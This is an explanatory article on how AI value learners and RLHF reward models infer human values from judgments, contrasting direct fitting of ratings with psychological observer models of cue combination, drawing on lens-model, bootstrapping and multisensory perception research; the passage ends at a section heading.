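# Learning human values from judgments: modeling how people combine cues versus fitting what they say

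## What a judgment contains and what a value learner needs from it

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research in which an AI system infers what people value from their judgments or behavior, so that programmers do not have to write its goals by hand. Any system that does this is a value learner. According to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in 2011 in *Learning What to Value*. His agent would consider many possible utility functions and weight each by its probability given what the agent had observed. The most common kind of value learner today is the reward model, which is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of fitting large language models to what people want. In RLHF, developers ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, train a reward model to score answers as those people did,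 and then train the language model to earn high scores.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant produces two answers. Answer A runs to two hundred words, with background on each drug and a tidy list of precautions, but gets the key point wrong. Answer B gives the correct advice in forty words. A rater who isn't a pharmacist picks A. That choice enters the training data as a point in A's favor, but it isn't obvious what it is evidence of. The rater may have taken length as a sign of expertise, may like detail, or may have been tired after a long shift and picked the answer that looked fuller.

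A judgment is the estimate, rating or choice a person gives when asked, which in this case is the choice of A. A cue is a piece of information, such as length, that the person uses, knowingly or not, to reach the judgment. The cue weight is how much the judgment changes when that cue changes by one unit and the others stay fixed. Psychologists have long described judgment this way, as in Hammond's 1955 lens model, where a judge cannot see a quality such as accuracy directly and has to infer it from cues that track it imperfectly.

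Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated weights of this kind from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features they measured, length was most strongly associated with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. An earlier survey had asked participants what mattered to them in an AI answer, but it didn't mention length. Because the data are observational, these associations approximate cue weights but don't prove that length itself affected the ratings. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

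If the rater saw the same pair again next week, they might choose B. This kind of random noise cancels out when a researcher averages over enough judgments. A systematic bias remains after averaging because it shifts judgments in a consistent direction. If raters favor longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, ten thousand more comparisons will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

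Whether giving weight to a cue counts as a bias depends on what the judgment was supposed to measure, which can be hard to say for a cue like length. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments, using rules that caught mainly explicit requests, and found that 24% of participants had at some point asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations. So some of the weight on length reflects what people want, and a learner that removed all of it would discard a preference along with an error.

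### Three possible targets

A value learner could try to predict the judgment a person will give, infer the internal estimate behind that judgment, or learn about the thing the person is estimating or valuing. In the example of the two answers about medicines, the first learner succeeds if it predicts the choice of A. The second has to infer how accurate and useful the rater took each answer to be. The third has to find out which answer is actually safe to follow, or which serves what the rater cares about.

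A person's internal estimate can differ from the fact even when nobody is careless. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They varied the length of the explanations. For one of the models, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34, while a third version, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant placed more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, where 0.5 is guessing. A rater who picks A may therefore sincerely believe that A is the more reliable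 answer, and that belief may depend a good deal on A's length.

The judgment can also differ from the estimate. A rater may think B slightly more likely to be correct and still choose A, because leaving out a warning seems the worse mistake. Or the rater may have no firm view. Annotators in the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice when the experimenters had swapped their stated preferences, which makes it unlikely that they all held firm views of the two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place annotations on a spectrum that runs from no preference, as when someone has to rate a routine greeting, through preferences that people form on the spot, to stable ones. They also point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, so both can be consistent while answering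 different questions.

Perception researchers have an advantage because they can often measure what a person is estimating. When they ask someone to set a line so that it looks aligned with gravity, the setting gives that person's subjective visual vertical, and comparing it with a plumb line gives the size and direction of the error. In the medicine case, a pharmacist can similarly settle which answer is accurate, but no measurement can establish how much background the rater ought to want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. On that view, even a perfectly measured preference for A would be a product of the rater's values rather than the values themselves.

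Which target matters depends on the use. A company that only wants to forecast next month's ratings needs only the judgment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that designers rarely want only that. Designers of a recommender system train it to predict clicks but hope it will learn preferences, and accurate click predictions can hide its failure to do so.

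### Direct fitting and the logistic formula

Direct fitting means training a model to predict stated judgments, with no account of how people produced them. The standard reward model is the main example. It assigns each answer a single number, its reward r, and a formula turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

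The probability of choosing A follows a logistic curve. It is one half when the rewards are equal and climbs toward 1 as A's lead in reward grows. The rationality parameter β, which is zero or positive, sets how steeply it climbs. At β = 1, a lead of one unit gives A a 73% chance and a lead of two units gives 88%. At β = 3, a lead of one unit gives 95%. At β = 0, the chance is 50% whatever the rewards.

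The formula has two names because it comes from two models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. In their version, each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives the logistic form, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The same arithmetic relates the Elo ratings of two chess players to the odds of a game between them. The other name, Boltzmann rationality, refers to a more general model of choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it for choices from any set of options, where the probability of choosing each option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. A comparison is the case with two options. The paper shows that many other kinds of human feedback also fit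 this model, including physical corrections to a robot's motion and a decision to switch the robot off.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. They usually leave β at 1. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving β changes none of the predictions. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some items whose rewards the researcher already knows.

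The formula models only one trait of the rater, consistency, which β measures. It assumes that people choose the less rewarding answer only by chance, and that how often they do so depends on how close the two rewards are and on nothing else about the answers. For any positive β, the more rewarding answer must therefore win more than half the time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, a long, mistaken answer, to B. No value of β can fit that majority if B has the higher reward, because lowering β only moves the predicted share for A toward 50%, never past it. The formula can fit the data only by giving A the higher reward and treating the other 40% of choices as error. With β at 1, A's fitted reward exceeds B's by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. More raters with the same preference would make that estimate more precise without shrinking it. A shared preference for length therefore becomes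 part of the reward, where nothing distinguishes it from a real merit of the answer.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, make the same criticism of a fixed β and propose varying it from one comparison to the next. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards to people's comparisons of short video clips of an agent's behavior. It assumed that people respond at random in 10% of cases, since they make some mistakes however wide the gap in quality. This adjustment keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, but it does not address the problem because the errors it adds still have no direction.

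A model fitted directly to people's judgments can fail to predict them when the answers differ from those in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared reward models' preferences with the majority preference of three human judges on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with the human preference (−0.12) but clearly positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36). They suggest that the reward models had magnified small imbalances in their training data. They also caution that a feature is easier to notice when it stands alone in a pair than when it is mixed with others, so people may penalize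 padding in these pairs but reward it in ordinary answers, where they don't notice it.

### The observer model

Vision scientists and others who study perception instead write down an explicit model of how a person turns noisy cues into a judgment, and fit that model. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (Manning, Naecker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual form. The observer has only a noisy measurement of the state of the world. The likelihood is how probable that measurement would be under each possible state. The prior is what the observer expects before any cue arrives on this occasion. Combining the two gives the observer's belief about the world. A loss function, which specifies how bad the observer considers an error of each size, then turns that belief into a response. The stimulus, the estimate and the response each have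 their own symbol, so the three targets are distinct from the outset.

The rater of the two medical answers fits the scheme loosely. A quick reading gives a rough impression of each answer, and a second reading might give a different one. This variation is the noise. The prior is the rater's expectation, before reading, that the assistant will be right most of the time. The weight on length would come largely from the likelihood, if the rater assumes that a source that knows the subject is much more likely to produce a long, orderly answer than one that doesn't. That assumption may hold for human experts but not for a program that can produce two hundred fluent words on anything, in which case sensible reasoning leads to a systematic bias. The loss function is the rater's sense of which mistake would be worse.

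A learner with such a model could attribute part of the 60% vote to the rater's assumption about length and infer what the rater would have concluded without it, so it would not have to credit A with a lead of 0.41. The correction would be only as accurate as the model's account of that assumption.

Researchers take three positions on whether this is worth attempting. The first is that a learner should fit stated judgments directly, because with plenty of varied data a flexible model will predict people better than any theory of how they think. The second, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues defend, is that a learner should model how the mind produces behavior and work backward from the behavior to the mental state. The third is that neither method can separate a person's errors from their values on its own, because any observed behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable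 account of the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

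## The case for fitting stated judgments directly

With enough judgments, direct fitting averages out their random noise. A flexible model can also fit whatever pattern the judgments follow, so researchers don't have to assume how the mind works before using it. An observer model requires such an assumption, and if it is wrong, the model can, for example, treat a real wish for detail as an error. A plain regression avoids this risk because it doesn't separate wishes from errors.

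Psychologists have built such regressions since the 1950s, often for tasks where they could check experts' answers against the facts. Their results are the best evidence for direct fitting.

### The two sides of the lens

Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the lens metaphor to his colleague Fritz Heider, who held that people perceive an object only through the information available to them, as if through a lens. Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955.

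A forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature from two cues, today's temperature and rainfall. Tomorrow's temperature is the criterion, the quantity the forecaster is trying to judge. On one side of the lens, a cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the criterion. On the other side, the cue's relation to the forecast shows how much the forecaster relies on it. The cues usually correlate with each other. Accuracy is the correlation between forecasts and actual temperatures over many days.

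In Hammond's example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Their estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that the best weighted sum of the four scores reached 0.48, so the typical clinician did about as well as any weighted sum of them could. Hammond also fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients, finding the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to those judgments. He then used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39 patients, and the median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85.

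Many later lens-model studies left out the criterion, often because none was available, and modeled only how people turned cues into judgments. Developers who train a reward model also lack a criterion.

When researchers do have a criterion, they can fit one regression to it and another to the judgments, using the same cues. The lens model equation, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, links accuracy to both:

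r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy. Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues, so it measures how predictable the environment is. Rₛ is the same correlation for the judgments, and researchers usually read it as the judge's consistency. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it equals 1 when the judge's weights are in the right proportions. C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up valid information that a weighted sum misses, such as a predictive pattern among the cues or a cue the researcher didn't record.

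### Replacing judges with models of themselves

The equation suggests that one can improve on an expert by fitting a regression to the expert's own judgments and using its predictions in the expert's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name). Fitting the regression requires no information about the criterion. Henry Wallace, later U.S. vice president, suggested modeling judges this way in a 1923 article about corn judges.

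Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on psychiatric diagnosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using only a profile of eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Every patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked how well the ratings and the model's predictions each matched the diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the models. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the other half, the models were still more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted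 them to only a tenth of the profiles, they were more accurate in 72%.

The lens model equation accounts for this result. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The equation's first term is then 0.24 and its second is 0.05, which add up to the clinician's accuracy of 0.28, apart from rounding. The model applies the clinician's weights consistently, so its own Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is G times Rₑ, or 0.31. The 0.07 it gains from consistency is more than the 0.05 it loses by leaving out whatever the clinician noticed beyond a weighted sum.

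Goldberg got even better results by averaging all 29 ratings for each patient. These averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed much of the noise and the regression discarded some real insight. A more flexible model might have kept that insight, which is one reason to prefer flexible models when there are enough judgments to fit them.

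The advantage also appears outside psychiatry. A working-paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model statistics from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. The models' advantage was larger when judges were inexperienced or inconsistent, and smaller when judges had to work out the cue values themselves. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

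The 0.64 figure probably overstates the models' performance somewhat, because Karelaia and Hogarth computed it from the equation and did not test each model on new cases. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) add in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other artifacts of study design. Goldberg's tests on new cases make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artifact, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

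### How little the exact weights matter

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Robyn Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his 1971 explanation that the regression extracts the expert's wisdom and leaves out the errors made on bad days. After giving that explanation, he had an assistant build linear models with random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight in advance, so that every cue counted in the sensible direction, and drew the size at random, 10,000 times for each task. On average, the random models outperformed the models of experts.

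Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparisons in 1974. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents them again for five studies, with the milder conclusion that random models do about as well as models of judges. Each number below is a correlation with the criterion. The last column gives the highest correlation any weighted sum could achieve on the same cases.

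| What people judged | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
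| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal-weight models predicted outcomes better than the models of the judges in every task. An equal-weight model puts the cues on a common scale, reverses any cue for which a higher value predicts a lower outcome, and adds them up. In the three tasks about students, equal weights even predicted new cases better than regressions fitted to actual outcomes, because the samples were too small to give the regressions stable weights.

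Dawes's explanation is that accuracy falls very little as the weights move away from the best ones, a property he calls a flat maximum. If one judge counts cue X twice as heavily as cue Y and another does the reverse, their scores correlate 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated, and more when X and Y tend to go together. The experts' main contribution was knowing which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

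This makes direct fitting very forgiving for anyone who only wants predictions. It is more worrying for anyone who wants to learn values, because a model can predict a person's ratings well while getting their priorities wrong. For example, it might give Y twice as much weight as X when the person cares twice as much about X.

Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping, in which the judges beat the models of their judgments, and it shows that even a plain regression depends on assumptions. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers. Both analyses used the same judgments, so whether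 the officers or their models did better depended on how the analyst coded the cues.

### Why a consistent bias survives

Averaging and regression remove only errors that are unrelated to the cues. Suppose a clinician's ratings follow this rule, where Y is a questionnaire score that has no bearing on the diagnosis:

rating = 0.5 · X + 0.3 · Y + noise

If the noise is unrelated to X and Y, a regression on many ratings will recover weights close to 0.5 and 0.3. More noise makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. The 0.3 is a mistake, but it is as systematic as the 0.5, so we can't identify it as a mistake from the ratings alone. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that a model of judges with common misconceptions would also weight the information improperly.

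In the lens model equation, noise in a judge's answers lowers Rₛ, while weighting the cues wrongly lowers G. Replacing the judge with a model of that judge raises Rₛ to 1 but leaves G unchanged. For Goldberg's clinicians, this raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31, whereas also correcting the weights would have raised it to 0.46. The clinicians also seem to have shared much of this misweighting, because averaging across all 29 raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72.

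Goldberg used the patients' diagnoses to compute G, which a learner that has only ratings cannot do, so predicting the ratings well doesn't show that the weights behind them are right. Correlations are also unaffected by constant errors. If a clinician rated every patient two points too psychotic, his accuracy by this measure would be the same as if he had not made that error.

### What a regression describes

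Even a regression that predicted every judgment perfectly would not show how the person reached them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, illustrates this with two judges who combine the same two positive scores. One computes X + Y and the other computes √(X² + Y² + 2XY). Their answers are always identical, so no number of judgments could show which formula a person was using. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula alone is a correct but incomplete description of either.

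Linear models are especially easy to mistake for descriptions of how people judge because they fit so many processes. If more of a cue always pushes a judgment in the same direction, a weighted sum will usually come close to the real rule, and noise in the cues tends to bring it closer. In 1972 Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" for this reason. Hammond later reached a similar view. In 1964 he and his colleagues had called clinicians' inferences nearly identical to multiple regression, but Dhami and Mumpower recount that he admitted in 1996 that he had overemphasized the technique.

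The individual weights can mislead too. Hoffman gives a case in which judgments correlate 0.4 with one cue and not at all with a second, while the two cues correlate about 0.71 with each other. The regression then assigns the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.57, and it would do so even if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman's remedy was a "relative weight", which is a cue's regression weight times its correlation with the judgments, divided by the share of variance the regression explains. Here it gives the first cue all the weight and the second none.

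Hoffman did not think any of this counted against using such models. He thought scientists need models that predict, whether or not those models resemble what goes on inside the judge. That defense is enough for a company that only wants to forecast ratings, but it doesn't help a learner meant to infer what the rater believed or wanted.

### Asking people for their weights

If regressions are hard to interpret, one could ask people how much each cue matters to them. Hoffman tried this by having judges divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. Two of the judges had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. One judge's points agreed closely with the relative weights from the regression. The other's differed noticeably, most of all on three cues, even though the regression predicted that judge's estimates better (a correlation of 0.95, against 0.83).

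In a third case, a counseling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In an interview, the psychologist described looking for overall patterns, treating some scores as pairs and mostly ignoring scores near the average. Hoffman reports a model built to this description, with curved effects, combined cues and weights fitted to the psychologist's ratings. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with those ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the original scores reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both paired cues, and Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

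In this small example, a theory of how the judge combines cues did worse than no theory, even though the judge supplied it. Hoffman cautions against generalizing from a sample of one. His cases show that people can be wrong about their own cue weights, but not how often they are. Telling people their weights may not help much. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that feedback about a judge's own policy improved accuracy, but information about how the cues relate to the criterion did improve it.

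Stated weights may still be worth collecting. If a rater says that length shouldn't matter but rewards it heavily, the gap is a reason to suspect a bias. It could equally mean that the rater has a genuine preference they haven't noticed.

### The mix of cues

Goldberg drew his new cases from the same pool of patients as the cases he used to fit the models. This kind of test shows that the weights are stable under the original conditions, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the correlations between the cues change.

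Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, and a model predicts the ratings using only length. Accuracy, length and ratings are on a common scale, and accuracy and length correlate 0.6 in the training answers. If the ratings track accuracy exactly, the regression will give length a weight of 0.6. If a new assistant then writes wrong answers that are as long as its right ones, the correlation drops to zero. The rater hasn't changed, but the correct weight on length is now zero and the model still uses 0.6. Recording accuracy as a second cue would fix this example, but only because the developer happened to know what was missing.

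Brunswik's answer was representative design, which Hammond promoted throughout his career. It requires the cues in a study to have the same ranges, correlations and links to the criterion as in the setting the researcher wants to generalize to. Few studies met this standard. Of the laboratory studies whose tasks Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, 62% used cues with no overlap, while every field study had some overlap. They also point out that people may switch between overlapping cues from one case to the next, which a single set of weights per person cannot capture.

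More flexible models, including the large networks that researchers now train on human choices, can learn that a cue matters more in some situations than in others, but only from situations in their data. Training an AI system to earn a high reward makes this harder, because the system produces more of whatever the fitted weights score highly, which changes the mix of cues that raters see.

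## The case for modeling the person who judges

More data help a regression predict what people will say or do, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that its designers often want to learn the mental state behind that behavior. A hospital that automates the reading of X-rays wants the radiologist's expertise, and a company that ranks posts may want to know what its users would like to see, but both can record only behavior. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backward from the behavior to the mental state.

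They imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner finishes any bag of chips within reach but would rather eat fewer chips, so the owner used to buy only small bags. With more data, the pantry predicts the owner's eating more accurately and orders bigger bags.

They compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a pulse of sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 meters away. A longer record of echoes might help the crew predict the next echo, but they would still need the physics to work out how far away anything is.

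The problem is much harder with people than with sound. Physicists can check the speed of sound against objects at known distances, but psychologists can usually say only which way an influence pushes behavior, not by how much. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that the formal models needed for inversion are mostly lacking.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's medical example is fatigue. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. If tired radiologists tend to miss faint signs of disease, an algorithm trained on diagnoses from the whole shift will learn to miss them too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no medical algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. That record would let developers measure how diagnoses drift over a shift. To correct the drift, they would also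 have to assume that the fresh diagnoses are closer to the radiologist's real opinion, which the diagnoses alone can't establish.

### Fast and slow choices on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar gap between behavior and preference on Facebook. They compared the News Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts, with the People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. People tend to scroll through posts quickly and to think longer about whom to befriend. Earlier psychology research had found that people favor their own group more in snap decisions than in slow ones, so the researchers expected more of this bias in News Feed.

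In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts from people near the top of their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The users' ratings showed no significant preference for their own race. The researchers detected no gap in the friend suggestions and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The gap in the feed was 1.11 places, and they again detected none in the friend suggestions, though with less precision.

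The audit is consistent with the feed's algorithm having learned from hasty behavior, but it doesn't show that haste was the cause. The two algorithms differ in other ways, and the researchers couldn't see how either one works. They also asked a different question about friend suggestions, which was how familiar each suggested person was.

Agan and colleagues tested haste more directly in a laboratory experiment. They had 981 people choose movies recommended by strangers, to whom they randomly assigned names suggesting a race and gender. Participants who had five minutes and a fast-running clock were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those who had fifteen minutes. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one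 place for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant own-group preference in people's choices in either condition, so the effect of haste on the choices themselves is uncertain.

If haste has this effect, the weight a person gives a cue can change without any change in their values. A regression fitted to hurried choices would recover the hurried weights. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, learning which kinds of posts attract more clicks than those answers would predict, and correcting the rankings for everyone. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also recommend collecting stated preferences but warn against relying on them entirely, because people often can't explain their own preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan want an explicit mathematical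 model of how a mental state produces behavior. Perception researchers already have such a model for simple judgments and have used it for several, including the location of a sound, the size of an object and the direction of gravity.

### The rule for combining cues

Ma and Pouget (2008), in *Linking neurons to behavior in multisensory perception*, use the example of someone trying to locate a predator in the bushes. The person hears faint footsteps and sees some leaves move. Let s be the animal's true position, x₁ the position suggested by the sound, and x₂ the position suggested by the movement. Each cue misses s by a random amount that follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ₁² for the sound and σ₂² for the movement. The likelihood of receiving x₁ when the animal is at s is then proportional to

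exp(−(x₁ − s)² / 2σ₁²)

and x₂ has a likelihood of the same form. If the two errors are independent, the likelihood of receiving both cues is the product of the two. The person may also have a prior, such as an expectation that predators stay near the stream. Suppose that it is Gaussian too, with mean μ and variance σ₀². By Bayes' rule, the person's belief about s is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the belief is proportional to

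exp(−½ · [(s − x₁)²/σ₁² + (s − x₂)²/σ₂² + (s − μ)²/σ₀²])

The bracket is quadratic in s, so this is another bell curve. It peaks where the bracket is smallest, and setting the derivative to zero gives the position of the peak:

ŝ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂² + μ/σ₀²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₀²)

The best estimate is therefore a weighted average. Each cue's weight is its precision, the inverse of its variance, divided by the total precision, so the weights add up to 1. The prior acts as one more cue whose reading is always μ. The precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the separate precisions, so a second cue helps even when it is noisier than the first.

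The peak of a bell curve is also its mean and median, so it is the best response under many loss functions, including those that penalize the size of an error or its square. An observer who minds errors in one direction more than in the other will shift the response away from the peak.

The rule also assumes that the cues come from the same source. If the wind moved the leaves, averaging the two positions would make the estimate worse. People seem to allow for this, since they tend to discount one cue when two disagree strongly.

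### Testing the rule with sight and touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of the rule in 2002. They had people judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 millimeters tall, by sight, touch or both. Participants saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. This let Ernst and Banks make the bar look one height and feel another. They also made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise.

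They first measured each sense separately. Participants saw or felt two bars, one after the other for a second each, and said which was taller. The threshold was the extra height a bar needed for people to call it taller than the standard bar 84% of the time. For touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For sight it rose from about 4% without added noise to about 20% at the highest noise level. A threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, so the thresholds are enough to predict the weights. Sight should get a weight of 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.04²) = 0.82 without added noise, and 0.15 at the highest noise level.

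Then participants judged the bars with both senses. One bar's seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimeters. The other bar's matched, and Ernst and Banks varied its height to find where the two bars seemed equally tall. If a bar looks 58 millimeters tall and feels 52, an observer with the predicted weights should match it to a bar of about 56.9 millimeters when the dots are clear and 52.9 when they are noisiest. The observed weights were close to the predictions at every level of noise, and so were the thresholds for both senses together, which under the rule should be lower than for either sense alone.

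Only four people took part, but the design made it a demanding test. The predictions for the two senses together came from measurements of each sense alone, so Ernst and Banks had no weights to adjust afterward. They mixed the noise levels at random and gave no feedback, so participants must have adjusted their weights within the second that each bar was present. When asked afterward, none of the participants had noticed that the two senses sometimes disagreed.

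### A rater short of time

The same rule can serve as a simplified model of someone who rates an AI assistant's answers. Suppose answer quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the rater's prior matches this. The rater has two cues. One is an impression of the answer's substance, formed by checking what it says, with a noise variance of 1. The other is fluency, with a noise variance of 4. Fluency is a noisy cue to quality even if the rater perceives it accurately, because a well-written answer can be wrong.

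The precisions are 0.25 for the prior, 1 for substance and 0.25 for fluency, for a total of 1.5. Dividing each by the total gives the weights in the third column below. Suppose the company then cuts the time allowed for each answer, and hurried reading raises the noise variance of the substance cue from 1 to 4.

| | Precision, enough time | Weight, enough time | Precision, hurried | Weight, hurried |
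|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Fluency is as informative as before, but its weight has doubled because the hurried rater has less other evidence of quality. If a developer makes an answer 3 units more fluent without improving it, its rating rises by 0.5 when the rater has enough time and by 1.0 when the rater is hurried. A regression fitted to the unhurried ratings would still predict 0.5 for a hurried rater, while the observer model predicts 1.0 once someone has measured how noisy hurried reading is. A researcher could measure that noise separately, as Ernst and Banks did for sight, by asking hurried raters to pick the better of two equally fluent answers whose quality experts have already established.

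With direct fitting, the developer could record the time limit and let the regression learn its effect. This would work if the training data already included hurried ratings of answers that varied in both substance and fluency. But the observer model can make the prediction before anyone has collected such ratings.

The model also matters for inferring what a rater thought of an answer's substance from the rating. Suppose a hurried rater gives 2.0 to an answer whose fluency is 4.5. Fluency contributed a third of 4.5, or 1.5, which leaves 0.5 from substance. Dividing that by the substance weight of 0.33 gives an impression of 1.5. A learner that used the unhurried weights would subtract only 0.75 for fluency, divide the remaining 1.25 by 0.67, and get about 1.9. It would overestimate the rater's impression of the substance because it underestimated the effect of fluency.

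All of this assumes that the rater uses fluency only as evidence of quality and doesn't also enjoy it for its own sake.

### People who depart from the rule

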